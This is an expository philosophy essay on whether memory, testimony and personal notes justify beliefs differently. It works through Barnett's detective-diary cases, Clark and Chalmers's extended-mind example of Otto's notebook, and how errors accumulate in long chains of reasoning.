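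The choice between these comparisons matters only if remembering and being told justify beliefs in different ways, and many philosophers have thought they don't. Tyler Burge and David Owens hold that both can pass on good reasons from an earlier thinker to a later one. Others hold that both only supply evidence of what someone once thought. In *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* (2015), David James Barnett argues instead that memory keeps a person's reasons, whereas testimony (what people tell one another) only supplies evidence, and that a diary counts as testimony even when its reader wrote it. He knew of only one other philosopher, Anna-Sara Malmgren, who had argued that memory and testimony differ fundamentally.

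### The detective's diary

Barnett begins with a detective who examines the clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed the murder. Later the detective tells the chief of police that it was Plum, without recalling the clues. Whether the detective is justified seems to depend on how good the clues are, since they persuaded him and he hasn't changed his mind. The chief knows only that the detective blames Plum, so whether the chief is justified seems to depend on his reasons for trusting the detective.

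In the sequel, years have passed and the detective has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion. He finds his long-lost diary and reads that Plum was guilty. He seems to be in the same position as the chief, who would learn exactly as much from the same page. But he also seems to be in the same position as his younger self, who remembered that Plum was guilty but not why. If the chief and the younger detective are in different positions, at least one of these comparisons is wrong.

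Barnett keeps the comparison with the chief and gives up the other one. He argues from three cases. In each, you end up with two unrelated beliefs, *p* and *q*, and someone had good reasons for *p* but bad reasons for *q*.

- *Two Sources.* Sherlock, who is reliable and has good reasons, tells you that *p*. Clouseau, who is unreliable and has none, tells you that *q*. Your evidence does not favour either man over the other, and you believe them both.
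- *Two Beliefs.* On Monday you came to believe *p* for good reasons, and on Tuesday you came to believe *q* for bad ones. It is now Wednesday. You have forgotten nothing, reconsidered nothing and learned nothing relevant. You recall both conclusions without bringing your reasons to mind.
- *Two Entries.* Years ago you believed *p* for good reasons and *q* for bad ones, and you wrote both in your diary along with the reasons. You have since forgotten all of it. Today you read the two conclusions, but not the reasons, and believe both.

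The descriptions leave open how much you know about the reliability of the two men, your memory or your diary. For each case, Barnett asks whether *p* and *q* must be equally justified however one fills in those details. He answers yes for the two men and the two diary entries, but no for the two remembered beliefs.

### Sherlock and Clouseau

Barnett calls his own view of testimony the naive theory, because many philosophers find it appealing when they first consider the subject. On this theory, when someone tells you that *p*, you first learn only that she says so. Whether you are justified in then believing *p* depends on your justification for thinking that she is sincere and reliable, not on whether she really is. That justification might come from her track record, or you might have a default right to trust people. Either way, your beliefs in Sherlock's claim and in Clouseau's are equally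 justified.

On the rival view, transmissivism, a speaker's reasons can justify a hearer's belief even though the hearer doesn't have those reasons. Sherlock's good reasons then justify your belief that *p*, and your belief that *q* is unjustified because Clouseau had no good reasons to pass on. A reliabilist can reach the same conclusion by looking at how often each man is right.

Your belief in Sherlock's claim clearly has something in its favor that your belief in Clouseau's lacks. Barnett agrees that a speaker's reasons usually matter for whether the hearer gains *knowledge*. But he denies that they matter for justification, because he thinks calling a belief justified means recommending it to someone in that situation. If he is right about what justification means, transmissivism implies that you ought to believe Sherlock and ought not to believe Clouseau. Barnett argues that this cannot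 be so. In his argument below, O stands for "you ought", B for believing, and W for withholding belief, which covers every attitude to a claim other than believing it.

1. If you ought not to believe Clouseau's claim, you ought to withhold belief from it: O(¬B*q*) → O(W*q*). Once you have considered the claim, you have to do one or the other.
2. You ought not to believe Sherlock's claim while withholding belief from Clouseau's: O¬(B*p* ∧ W*q*). You are aware of no reason to trust one man more than the other, so this combination would be flagrantly irrational.
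3. So it cannot be true both that you ought to believe Sherlock's claim and that you ought to withhold belief from Clouseau's: ¬(O(B*p*) ∧ O(W*q*)). If you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both, and nobody can be obliged to do what she is obliged not to do.
4. So it cannot be true both that you ought to believe Sherlock's claim and that you ought not to believe Clouseau's: ¬(O(B*p*) ∧ O(¬B*q*)). By the first step, the second of these obligations would bring with it an obligation to withhold belief, which the third step rules out.

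Some philosophers think that justification only permits a belief and never requires it. For this view, Barnett replaces the first step with Existence, his principle that at least one attitude you could take to a claim is justified, whatever your evidence. So if believing Clouseau is unjustified, withholding belief must be justified.

The third step is harder to repair because two attitudes can each be permitted without being permitted together, whereas two obligations combine into an obligation to do both. If the weather reports are ambiguous, perhaps you may believe that it will be both rainy and cloudy, or withhold belief from both claims, but you may not believe in the rain and withhold belief about the clouds. A transmissivist could try saying the same about the two detectives. But in the weather case you have a choice about the clouds, and your choice limits what you may think about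 the rain. The transmissivist gives you no such choice about Clouseau's claim, since she thinks withholding belief is the only justified attitude to it. It would be strange if taking that attitude meant you were no longer permitted to believe Sherlock.

A determined externalist can instead reject the link between justification and rationality, and say that you are justified in believing only Sherlock, however arbitrary that would seem to you. Barnett points out that even externalists usually add a condition about defeaters, but that condition does not apply in Two Sources, because neither belief looks irrational until you hold it without the other. He also replies that transmissivists who reject the link lose their main support, the likeness between testimony and memory. He thinks the corresponding view of memory never requires anyone to hold an irrational combination of beliefs.

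The second reply doesn't affect reliabilists, whose view never depended on the likeness to memory. The first reply will persuade them only if they already care about how things look from the believer's point of view. The argument is therefore much stronger against Owens than against Goldman, because Owens distinguishes transmissivism from reliabilism by tying justification to reasons.

### Is memory like a diary?

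Preservationism, which Barnett calls preservativism, is the counterpart of transmissivism for memory. In his version, memory preserves a belief's lack of justification as well as its justification, so in Two Beliefs your belief that *p* is still justified on Wednesday and your belief that *q* is still unjustified.

The diary model is the counterpart of the naive theory. According to this model, when you seem to remember that *p*, you first become aware only of a fact about yourself, that you seem to remember it. Your justification for believing *p* then depends on your justification for assuming that your apparent memories are a reliable guide to what you used to think, and that what you used to think was mostly true. Both conclusions in Two Beliefs come to mind in the same way, so on this model they are equally justified.

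The diary model goes further than the claim that forgotten evidence no longer counts. On this model, evidence still in your memory doesn't count either, unless you are recalling it at the moment. When the old detective reads in the diary that it was Plum, his belief gets no support from clues on pages he hasn't read, even though he could easily turn to them. A diary theorist treats reasons you could recall but haven't recalled like those unread clues.

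Barnett traces the model from Descartes to Roderick Chisholm, Richard Feldman and John Pollock. Pollock had a good reason for it. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, so they work through even a fairly simple argument a few lines at a time. By the end of a long argument, they are no longer thinking of the first premises. If only their present thoughts can be their reasons, they must be relying on seeming to remember the intermediate steps. Pollock may have meant that this experience itself supports the belief, but Barnett's objections apply to that version too.

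The argument about Sherlock and Clouseau does not carry over to Two Beliefs, because its second step is false there. On Wednesday your bad reasons for *q* are still stored in your memory. You could think about them, see that they are bad, and give up *q* while keeping *p*, and this would not be arbitrary. A preservativist can therefore call your belief that *q* unjustified without recommending an irrational combination of attitudes.

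Barnett also argues directly for preservativism. If you believed *p* for good reasons on Monday and *q* for bad reasons on Tuesday, and you still hold both beliefs for the same reasons on Wednesday, your belief in *p* should still be justified and your belief in *q* should still be unjustified. A diary theorist has to say that your reasons for both beliefs have changed, even though you have learned, forgotten and reconsidered nothing.

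Barnett finds this hard to believe. Your belief about a close friend's name is a stored belief most of the time. It would be odd if it became based on an experience of seeming to remember whenever you thought of the name, and stopped being so when you thought about something else.

The diary model at least fits the rest of Descartes's philosophy. He thought that the mind was immaterial and that memories of what we perceive were folds in the brain. To recall something, in his view, the mind must send the body's "animal spirits" through those folds, so the memory is stored outside the mind, like a page in a diary. Chisholm combined the diary model with a similar picture of the mind, except that he put the mind somewhere inside the head. Pollock rejected that picture. Barnett argues that Pollock still treated stored beliefs as if they were outside the mind, because he let them influence later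 thoughts but never serve as reasons for them.

### Is a note different because its reader wrote it?

A note is testimony whose reader is also its author. In conversation, Barnett often heard the suggestion that this is what makes a note different from other people's testimony, a view he calls the responsibility account. You aren't to blame if the detective Clouseau misleads you because he reasoned badly, but you are if your own diary misleads you because you reasoned badly years ago. If a belief is justified when the believer is blameless for holding it, then you can be justified in believing both detectives but not both of your diary entries.

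Unlike Barnett's account, this one groups notes with memories, on the grounds that a person is answerable for both. This fits ordinary practice to some extent, since people blame themselves for careless notes.

Barnett argues against this view with a case called Two Entries. You read two sentences in your own handwriting. You once had good reasons for the first but not for the second, *q*, and you can't tell now which is which. If you were justified in believing only the first, you would be justified in accepting one entry and withholding belief from the other, which would be as arbitrary as believing only Sherlock. You may well be to blame for having written *q* down, but that doesn't help you identify it now.

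In Two Entries, the reasons are still in the diary, on lines you haven't read. If you read them and saw that the reasons for *q* were bad, you would have grounds for treating the entries differently. Until you read them, the reasons don't help you, whereas in Two Beliefs you already have your reasons, even when you aren't thinking about them.

### What a person's reasons are

Barnett explains why that difference matters by looking at the reasons for which someone believes something. These are the considerations that convince that person it is true, and they need not include everything that caused the belief. The detective's clues helped cause the chief's belief, since without them the detective would never have mentioned Plum. But they cannot be the chief's reasons, because he has never heard of them. His reasons are that the detective says it was Plum and perhaps that the detective tends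 to be right.

Barnett links these reasons to justification by a principle he calls Connection. On this principle, reasons justify a person's belief only if she herself holds the belief for those reasons.

When the younger detective reports his conclusion, he still believes the facts about the clues and, because of them, that it was Plum. Memory has preserved his belief along with his reasons for it, so his justification still depends on the clues. When the old detective opens his diary, he has no belief about whether it was Plum. He forms a new one, and his reason is that his diary contains this entry. His justification depends on how good that reason is, just as the chief's would if the chief read the same page.

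On this account, the difference between notes and memories depends on where the mind ends. Barnett accepts that if a constantly used notebook were part of its owner's mind, as some philosophers claim, it should count as memory.

When the engineer reads in her notebook that valve B sticks, she may still believe it and remember her reasons. In that case the line only reminds her of what she thinks, and her belief is as good as her original test. If she has forgotten the whole matter, reading the line is like being told by someone else. Her belief is then new, and it is only as good as her reasons for trusting the notebook.

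### The case for likening testimony to memory

Burge reached his view of testimony by thinking about proofs. Christensen and Kornblith (1997) quote him at length in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* before criticising him. Burge says that when a mathematician in the middle of a long proof uses a line she established earlier, memory supplies the line and the confidence she had in it, but not the premise that she remembers proving it. If every use of memory brought in such a premise, all reasoning that takes time would need premises about memory, which Burge finds unacceptable.

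Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, develops this into an objection to the diary model. In the paper's example, Tamati uses Fermat's little theorem, a standard result about prime numbers, in a proof without going through the theorem's own proof again. Intuitively, he comes to know his result a priori, meaning that his justification doesn't rest on experience of the world. But on the diary model, he must be reasoning from the fact that he seems to remember the theorem. That is a contingent fact about him, so his knowledge of the result would not be a priori. The same would be true of nearly everyone who has done a proof of any length.

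Burge then extends the idea to conversation. He says you have to perceive someone's words to understand her, but what you take in is her claim, and your perception need not be part of what justifies you in accepting it. Perceiving words lets a claim pass from one mind to another, much as memory lets a claim pass from one time to another. If he is right, you can know a theorem a priori by being told it. And if memory and testimony both preserve a claim's justification, it hardly matters whether reading a notebook is more like remembering or being told.

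Christensen and Kornblith argue that perception plays a larger role in testimony than this. Suppose Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner. If Ben later gets evidence that he hallucinated her remark, he is no longer justified in believing that the sign is there. But if a diagram helps someone follow a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, and the diagram turns out to have been a hallucination, the proof is still good. So Ben's perception of the remark was part of his justification. They add that being told the time is much like reading it off a clock, and nobody thinks that people know a priori what their clocks show. The engineer's notebook is like Ben's case, since she would lose her justification if she learned that she had only dreamt the page.

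Weatherson agrees with Burge about memory but doesn't extend the view to testimony. When Tamati tells a friend his result, it is much less obvious that the friend knows it a priori than that Tamati does. On his view, it may also be reasonable to require hearers to have reasons to think a speaker reliable. A common objection is that small children learn from testimony but cannot judge who is reliable, and Weatherson answers that many experiments have found young children to be quite good at this. The same requirement may still be hopeless for memory, because nobody could gather information about how reliable her memory is without already relying on it.

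Owens defends transmissivism partly because he thinks we can satisfactorily answer sceptical doubts about testimony only if speakers' reasons can justify what hearers believe. He also allows for a separate kind of rationality that a speaker's reasons do not affect. Barnett replies that if transmitted justification is separate from rationality, it is no help against a sceptic who says it is irrational to believe what people tell us.

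Longworth (2021), in *Preserving Reasons*, offers a defense of the likeness between testimony and memory that Barnett's argument does not apply to. Transmissivists concede that the hearer lacks the speaker's reasons, but Longworth suggests that by accepting what Sherlock tells you, you may come to *have* his reasons, at second hand. Your reasons for the two beliefs would then not be equally good, so it would not follow that you must treat them alike.

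The obvious objection is that you would get Sherlock's reasons only after deciding to believe him, so they could not have guided that decision. Longworth grants that memory, unlike testimony, avoids this problem, since someone who remembers had her reasons all along. He answers that, with testimony, some reasons become available to a person only when she forms the belief they support. He also allows that you might need evidence in favour of a speaker before you could acquire the speaker's reasons. In Two Sources you have no evidence that favours Sherlock, so Longworth's view might not conflict with Barnett's verdict there. It would conflict with the naive theory in more ordinary cases. If it also held for notes, the old detective could regain the support of his clues without relearning what they were, which is difficult to accept.

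### Where Barnett's argument is weakest

Barnett restricts his argument about memory to easy cases, in which the believer formed her beliefs recently, still has all her evidence and has no reason to doubt her memory. He wants to show that the diary model fails even in these cases. But a theory can agree with much of the diary model and still handle them well.

Weatherson makes this objection using Two Beliefs, with a believer he calls Kim. Kim's evidence for *q* is still in his memory, and it is bad. A theorist who thinks that only Kim's present state matters can count this stored evidence as part of that state. She can add that once the evidence behind a judgment is available, the fact that one made the judgment adds no further support. Kim's usual reliability then doesn't support *q*, and the theorist reaches the same verdict as Barnett. Weatherson concludes that the case is a problem only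 for someone who counts only what is consciously in mind, a restriction he considers an implausible addition to the theory. Conee and Feldman seem able to give this reply, since they appeal to dispositions to recall.

Barnett's argument may support his opponents when the reasons for a belief have been forgotten. In a version of Two Beliefs where by Wednesday you have forgotten why you believed either *p* or *q*, you can no longer recall the bad reasons for *q* and reject them. You have no way to tell the two beliefs apart, so giving up one and keeping the other looks as arbitrary as trusting only Sherlock. By Barnett's reasoning about testimony and the diary, the two beliefs should then be equally justified. The diary theorist reaches the same verdict, as does Feldman in his discussion of forgotten defeat. Barnett notes that Feldman relied on a principle like Existence, but thinks it applies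 to such cases less straightforwardly than Feldman supposed. He also expects the diary model to contribute to the right account of forgotten evidence.

The engineer who remembers that valve B sticks but not how she found out is one of these harder cases. She has held her belief all along, like the younger detective, but has lost her grounds for it, like the old one. Under Barnett's principle of Connection, we should look to her reasons for holding the belief, but it's unclear what they are. Weatherson faces the same difficulty with a man who read on a hacked web page that the Astros won the 2005 baseball World Series. The White Sox won, but the man still believes it was the Astros and has forgotten the page. His evidence can't be the Astros' victory, which never happened, or the page, which he no longer remembers. Weatherson reluctantly suggests that it must be the man's apparent memory.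 So although Weatherson opposes the diary model, he falls back on something close to it when the original reasons are missing.

Weatherson also questions whether there is always a justified attitude. He compares Kim to Ned, who has foolishly decided to buy a wooden bed and is already driving to the shop. Buying the bed would be irrational, because Ned has evidence that he would much prefer a metal one. But reopening the question would also be irrational, since nothing new has come up and people can't keep reconsidering what they have settled. Weatherson thinks that Ned and Kim have each created a dilemma in which no option is fully rational.

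If he is right, Existence is false, and the argument against transmissivism that relies on permissions loses a premise. Barnett could reply that Existence concerns which attitude your evidence supports, not whether it is sensible to spend time re-examining that evidence. Supporters of the responsibility account could also use the possibility of such dilemmas as a new defence, saying that the reader in Two Entries has no justified option left because she reasoned badly years ago. This is less convincing for her than for Kim, who can still discover his mistake without looking anything up.

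Memory also may not keep beliefs and their reasons together as neatly as Barnett's account requires. Christensen and Kornblith describe two people who once learned, for good reasons, that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. Both have forgotten those reasons. Sophie still remembers the fact only because it fits in with other things she learned in an excellent course on the Vikings. Sam remembers it only because it fits in with what he read in a crackpot's book, which claims that the Vikings invented the light bulb but doesn't mention who reached America first. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's isn't, although both people formed the belief for good reasons and have kept it in memory. If they are right, whether a belief is justified can depend on what has sustained it since it was formed, and not just on the person's original reasons for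 it.

Sometimes it is also unclear whether memory has kept a belief at all. In an example of Weatherson's, Ankati says she hasn't changed planes at O'Hare for over five years. A friend mentions her trip to Hong Kong, and she remembers that she came back through O'Hare. If she believed this all along, she held contradictory beliefs when she spoke. If she didn't, her memory has just given her a new belief, as a diary would have done. Weatherson finds it more plausible here than in ordinary cases that her evidence is her present experience of remembering.

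## Can a notebook hold what its owner already believes?

Barnett's old detective had to form a new belief when he read his long-lost diary, but some people use a notebook all day. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that such a person can believe what is written in his notebook before he looks at it, because the notebook is part of his mind.

In Clark and Chalmers's example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the museum's address in his notebook, and also walks to 53rd Street. It seems clear that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she tried to recall it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed this before he opened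 his notebook.

### One step too many

Clark and Chalmers's argument relies on functionalism, the view that something is a belief because of the part it plays in a person's thought and action, whatever it is made of. We explain Inga's walk by her wish to see the exhibition and her belief about where the museum is, and they think we should explain Otto's the same way. If we said instead that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and finds out where the museum is when he looks, we would have to mention the notebook in explaining nearly everything he does. They call this "one step too many", since nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about what her memory contains.

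Clark and Chalmers also offer a test that philosophers call the parity principle. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily count as thinking inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking. So an opponent can't just point out that Otto's notebook is outside his skull, but has to find some other difference that matters.

Clark and Chalmers consider whether the differences between Otto's notebook and Inga's memory stop the notebook from holding his beliefs. Otto cannot read his notebook in the shower or in the dark, but Inga cannot consult her memory while she is asleep, and she keeps her beliefs. Otto also has to look at a page, while Inga recalls without seeing anything. But the robot in *The Terminator* sees what it recalls displayed in front of it, and that hardly means it didn't already believe the information.

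Clark and Chalmers then imagine Twin Otto, who is exactly like Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. He walks to 51st Street. They argue that the two men believe different things, although nothing in their heads differs. An internalist who accepted this would have to treat the notebook as part of Otto's mental life. On that view, two engineers who used their notebooks as Otto does would have different mental lives if someone had rewritten half of one notebook.

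### Four conditions

Clark and Chalmers identify four features of Otto's case that make it natural to call the entry a belief:

- *Constant use.* Otto rarely acts on a matter the notebook covers without consulting it.
- *Easy access.* He can get at the information without difficulty.
- *Automatic endorsement.* When he reads an entry, he accepts it at once.
- *Past endorsement.* He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

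The engineer's notebook doesn't qualify. She leaves it unopened for long periods, and when she reads the line about valve B she stops to wonder whether to believe it.

Clark and Chalmers are sure that the first three features matter but have doubts about the last, past conscious endorsement, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs they never consciously accepted, through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They also note that under this requirement, whether someone has a belief depends partly on their history. One could drop the requirement, or keep it but rely mostly on present features. This resembles the choice between time-slice and historical theories of justification, except that it concerns whether someone has a belief, not whether the belief is justified.

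Whether to keep the last condition matters if somebody changes "53rd" to "51st" in Otto's notebook overnight. Without the condition, Otto wakes up believing that the museum is on 51st Street, whereas with it he doesn't believe this until he reads the altered line. Clark and Chalmers raise the question of a tampered notebook but decline to give a general answer.

The last condition, past endorsement, also helps keep too much from counting as belief. Carter and Kallestrup (2018), in *Extended circularity*, discuss Telo, a man who looks up telephone numbers in a directory in his desk drawer. Clark's later list of conditions omits past endorsement, so under that list the directory could apparently qualify as part of Telo's memory, at least if he kept it close enough to hand. It is hard to accept, though, that he knows every number in it. Requiring past endorsement would exclude the directory,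 because Telo never accepted most of those numbers, but it would also exclude any beliefs that people acquire without conscious acceptance.

### What Otto's reason would be

Barnett retells the story with more detail about where Otto got his information. On Monday a trusted source tells Otto that the museum is on 53rd Street, and he writes down the address and who told him. By Tuesday he has forgotten both. On Wednesday he looks up the address but not the source.

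Suppose Otto believes on Tuesday that the museum is on 53rd Street. His reason can't be that the address is written in the notebook, because he hasn't looked, and it's implausible that he believes it for no reason. Barnett concludes that Otto's reason must be what the trusted source told him, and that the notebook has preserved this reason along with the belief. Unless opening the notebook changes Otto's reasons, he still has the same one on Wednesday.

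Barnett therefore accepts that if Otto's mind includes the notebook, his justification works as it does in ordinary remembering, not as it does when someone receives testimony. This follows from his principle of Connection, since the notebook would then preserve Otto's own reasons. But he doubts that Otto's mind does include the notebook. He has some sympathy for functionalism, but he is not convinced that the notebook's entries work just like stored beliefs. Whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind is a question for the philosophy of mind, and the answer determines how his justification works.

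In Clark and Chalmers's story, Otto may have written down only the address, without noting how he learned it. If the entry is a belief, he is like the woman who remembers that broccoli is healthy but has forgotten the article where she read it, and theories of forgotten evidence apply to him too.

Twin Otto has a worse problem. Suppose his source told him 53rd Street and he wrote down 51st by mistake. If the notebook is outside his mind, he has quite a good reason to believe the address is on 51st Street, because his generally accurate notebook says so. But if the entry was already his belief, what the source told him cannot support it, because the source gave a different address. So by Barnett's reasoning, counting a notebook as part of someone's mind seems to be able to weaken his justification as well as strengthen it.

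It is also unclear whether Otto remembers the address or learns it again when he reads his notebook. Carter and Kallestrup argue in *Extended Cognition and Propositional Memory* that anyone who counts the notebook as part of Otto's thinking should judge his knowledge by the same standard as Inga's. If a process would count as giving someone knowledge when it happens in the head, it should also count when part of it is on paper. But remembering something requires the right causal link to an earlier thought of it, and reading a note may not provide one.

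In a case from C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, a man sees a car accident and describes it to a friend. A blow to the head then makes him forget the accident completely, and the friend tells him what he had said. What he saw caused his present belief, by way of the friend, but he doesn't remember the accident. It would be arbitrary to rule out every causal route that leaves the body, since surgeons might one day remove part of a brain and put it back with its memories intact. Sven Bernecker instead requires an unbroken trace, such as a stored belief, between the earlier thought and the later one.

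Someone who can't produce his password but recognises it when the helpdesk reads it out still has a memory trace of it, but a man who decided not to learn his classmates' names and reads them in a yearbook years later seems to have none. Otto seems more like the man with the yearbook, because everything he comes to think is supplied by the page. But if the entry in his notebook was already a stored belief, it could itself be the trace. So we need to decide whether Clark and Chalmers are right that the entry was a belief before we can settle whether Otto remembers.

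### Human memory is not a notebook

In *Is external memory memory?*, Michaelian (2012) objects that Clark and Chalmers based their conditions on a false picture of human memory. He argues that only the first of their four conditions fits the psychological evidence. At any given moment, people can't retrieve much of what they have stored, which is useful because otherwise every reminder would bring back far too much. They also don't automatically accept what they do retrieve. Processes that psychologists call metamemory assess a recollection by features such as how detailed it is and how easily it came to mind, and people often reject it as a result. People also store much that they never believed, because what enters memory depends more on its relevance to them than on whether they accept it.

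Michaelian first tries loosening the conditions to fit these findings. The owner must have stored the information because it was relevant, must be able to retrieve at least some of it, and must decide whether to accept it. Otto's notebook meets these conditions, but they still ignore the fact that remembering partly rebuilds its content. Michaelian cites psychologists who think that memory for events is part of a wider ability to imagine situations, including future ones, and that this ability doesn't require exact copies of the past. A notebook, by contrast, is meant to keep what someone wrote in it unchanged. Michaelian concludes that "external memory" is not a kind of memory, despite its name.

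In *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, Loader (2013) raises the related objection that the story makes Inga's memory seem too much like a notebook, when it may be better to think of remembering as something she does.

Michaelian doesn't think his argument refutes the claim that minds extend beyond the head. If people had an organ in the head that kept sentences unchanged, we would count its work as part of their thinking, so by the parity principle we can count the notebook's work too. John Sutton goes further and treats the differences between notebooks and brains as an advantage. He holds that notebooks can become part of thinking by being good at tasks that brains do badly (Heersmink and Carter 2017, *The philosophy of memory technologies*).

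This supports the idea that thinking can extend into the world more than it supports the idea that beliefs can. A slide rule, for example, might contribute to a person's thinking without containing any of his beliefs. The notebook must hold Otto's beliefs and his reasons for them much as memory would before Barnett's conditional implies that he has his original source as a reason.

### Notes that other people can reach

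Sterelny (2004), in *Externalism, epistemic artefacts and the extended mind*, thinks it unhelpful to treat the things people think with as literal parts of their minds. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sterelny as fan of EC* (2010), he objects that Clark pays too little attention to tools that people share. Sharing a notebook affects how much its owner can trust it, because someone who can read it can usually write in it too.

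Clark and Chalmers don't see sharing as a barrier to belief, and allow that a waiter could hold some of a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals if the customer trusts and relies on him enough. Someone could take Otto's notebook, but Clark and Chalmers reply that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that the mere possibility doesn't stop her from having beliefs.

This seems right about whether Otto has the belief. It is less reassuring about whether the belief is justified. Hardly anyone is able to rewrite Inga's memory of an address, whereas any visitor with a pen can rewrite Otto's. How often that happens matters to a reliabilist, as it did for the engineer whose notebook a prankster had rewritten. (Psychologists have tested whether people notice such changes by secretly altering their lists.)

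### Believing without checking

Automatic endorsement makes Otto's notebook resemble a memory, but it also means he never asks whether he should believe an entry. This habit can be unreasonable. In Keith Lehrer's example, a man called TrueTemp has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. He does not know the device is there, and he accepts whatever it makes him think. Carter and Kallestrup observe that TrueTemp seems to meet all three of Clark's later conditions, yet most philosophers would deny that he knows the temperature.

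Some philosophers conclude that a person knows something only if she is right largely because of her own abilities. Krist Vaesen and others argue that someone who depends on a device like Otto's doesn't deserve enough credit for being right, while Christoph Kelp argues that such a person can. Carter and Kallestrup suggest that TrueTemp's problem may instead be that he has never recognised that his device is reliable. Duncan Pritchard similarly holds that a person who adopts a new device can't justifiably accept information from it if she has no view on whether it is reliable, though he allows that she can reasonably rely on her own memory without first endorsing it.

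Otto at least knows that he has a notebook, and he chose to use it. But Heersmink and Carter explain why it is hard for him to meet Pritchard's requirement. If he vouches for the notebook from memory, he relies on the faculty that is failing him. Using the notebook's own entries to show that it is reliable would be circular.

Clark describes a dilemma about Otto's notebook. If Otto inspects it as carefully as he would an instrument, he is treating it as equipment outside himself, but if he doesn't inspect it, it's hard to see how it could give him knowledge. Clark answers that the checking can happen unconsciously. Michaelian's account of metamemory suggests what that might involve, since Inga can reject a false recollection without deliberately examining it. Otto would need a similar sensitivity, perhaps a feeling of unease when an entry is in unfamiliar handwriting. Without it, he is more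 credulous than Inga, and endorsing entries automatically makes his notebook less like her memory.

The condition that Otto automatically endorse what he reads in his notebook may not need to be strict. The blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* presents it as implying that nobody can have a memory he distrusts, but a commenter replies that Clark and Chalmers never said all their conditions were necessary. Otto could then question an occasional entry and still believe most of what his notebook contains.

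### Can a device be better than the head?

Heersmink and Carter report an argument that information may be more secure on a device than in the head. Suppose someone tells you that a journal's deadline is 13 April. If you don't think about the date again, it will probably stay in your short-term memory for about twenty seconds. To keep it longer, you will probably have to connect it with other things you know, and even then drinking alcohol may prevent you from storing it. A modern Otto types the date into his phone, where it stays without further effort. Michaelian agrees that external records are better for exact copies and for facts you may not need for years. But he adds that Otto will often have trouble finding the right entry and will have to deal with many outdated ones.

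The argument depends on Otto being careful about the information he relies on, as Heersmink and Carter stipulate. It also covers only how well information survives after it is acquired, and a phone preserves a wrong deadline as well as a right one. It leaves out tampering too. Drink cannot change a date in Otto's phone, but anyone who knows his passcode can. If he forgets a deadline, he may notice that he doesn't know it, whereas a changed date looks like any other. The phone therefore has the advantage only if it is in fact secure, and Pritchard's requirement would have Otto take some view of whether it is.

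## How does relying on a record differ from working the conclusion out?

Otto took the museum's address from someone else, but many records hold conclusions that their owner worked out step by step and could work out again. Suppose the engineer's notebook also gives a safe pressure for the pipe behind valve B, which she calculated over two pages. She can copy the figure in a few seconds or take the afternoon to redo the calculation. Redoing it would show her the reasons for the figure, which seems safer, but she would still depend on memory and notes because nobody can hold two pages of reasons in mind at once.

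### Working something out also takes memory

Descartes discusses this in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished work of the 1620s. Suppose someone works out how a length A relates to B, then how B relates to C, C to D, and D to E. She does not yet see how A relates to E, and she can't work it out unless she remembers all four results. Descartes advises her to run through the chain repeatedly, in one continuous movement of thought, until she passes from the first link to the last so quickly that she seems to see the whole at once and hardly needs to rely on memory.

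This may work for four links, but not for two pages. Even with four, the engineer only shortens the time she has to remember each result. Tyler Burge makes a more general claim, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: "Any reasoning in time must rely on memory." Like the mathematician in his example of a long proof, the engineer at line 30 of her calculation can rely on line 4 without thinking about what supports it. She doesn't have to remember the figures if she writes the lines down, but she is then reading a note whenever she looks back at line 4.

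Working out a conclusion and reading it in a record both involve trusting the past, but they differ in what the reasoner can still check. In the middle of the calculation, the engineer can go back to the grounds for any line that looks odd. If she copies only the final figure, she no longer has those grounds to check.

Thomas Kelly uses extended reasoning to support historical theories of justification in *Historical versus current time slice theories in epistemology* (2016). He compares two reasoners who end in the same mental state, though only one of them makes a serious error on the way. We can imagine two engineers who reach the same line 12 of a calculation, one by deriving it correctly and the other by using a rule that doesn't apply. Both forget how they got the line and carry on identically from there. Only the careful engineer seems justified in her final figure, but a time-slice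 theorist has to say that the two are equally justified.

A time-slice theorist can reply that the careless engineer lacks knowledge but is still reasonable, and that both engineers would do the same thing if they rechecked line 12, so the old mistake makes no difference to what either should do next. That reply is easier to accept about a tabloid article someone read a year ago than about Kelly's case. In Kelly's case the mistake may be only a minute old, in an argument that is still going on, and on the time-slice view it would stop counting against the reasoner as soon as she forgot it.

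### Errors along a chain

The longer a chain of reasoning is, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. If each step is right with probability *r*, and mistakes at different steps are independent, then all *n* steps are right with probability *rⁿ*. If each step is 99% reliable, a chain of 20 steps has an 82% chance of being free of mistakes, and a chain of 100 has a 37% chance. The chance falls below one half at the 69th step.

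These are probabilities that every step is right, not that the conclusion is true. The conclusion can still be true if mistakes cancel out or don't affect the result. But if the engineer's figure is correct only because two mistakes cancelled out, she was lucky and doesn't know it.

The assumption that errors are independent matters a great deal. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth, when she is ill, she gets one step in ten wrong. Her steps are still 99% reliable on average, but a 100-step calculation done in one day is now free of mistakes about 90% of the time, because her errors are concentrated on the bad days. If she knows which days those were, she can judge a page much better by its date than by her average reliability.

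Reading the stored figure adds only a few new chances of error, such as a smudged digit or a misreading, but it keeps any mistake already in the calculation. Recalculating also carries a risk of error, because the new calculation is just as long. If the reasoner recalculates without looking at the old figure and gets the same number, that is strong evidence for it, since unrelated mistakes seldom lead to the same wrong number. If the numbers differ, at least one is wrong, and she has to look for the step where the two calculations first differ.

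### What rechecking changes

Checking each step can make a long calculation much more reliable. If a check catches nine in ten mistakes and introduces no new ones, it reduces the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%. A 100-step calculation is then free of mistakes 90% of the time.

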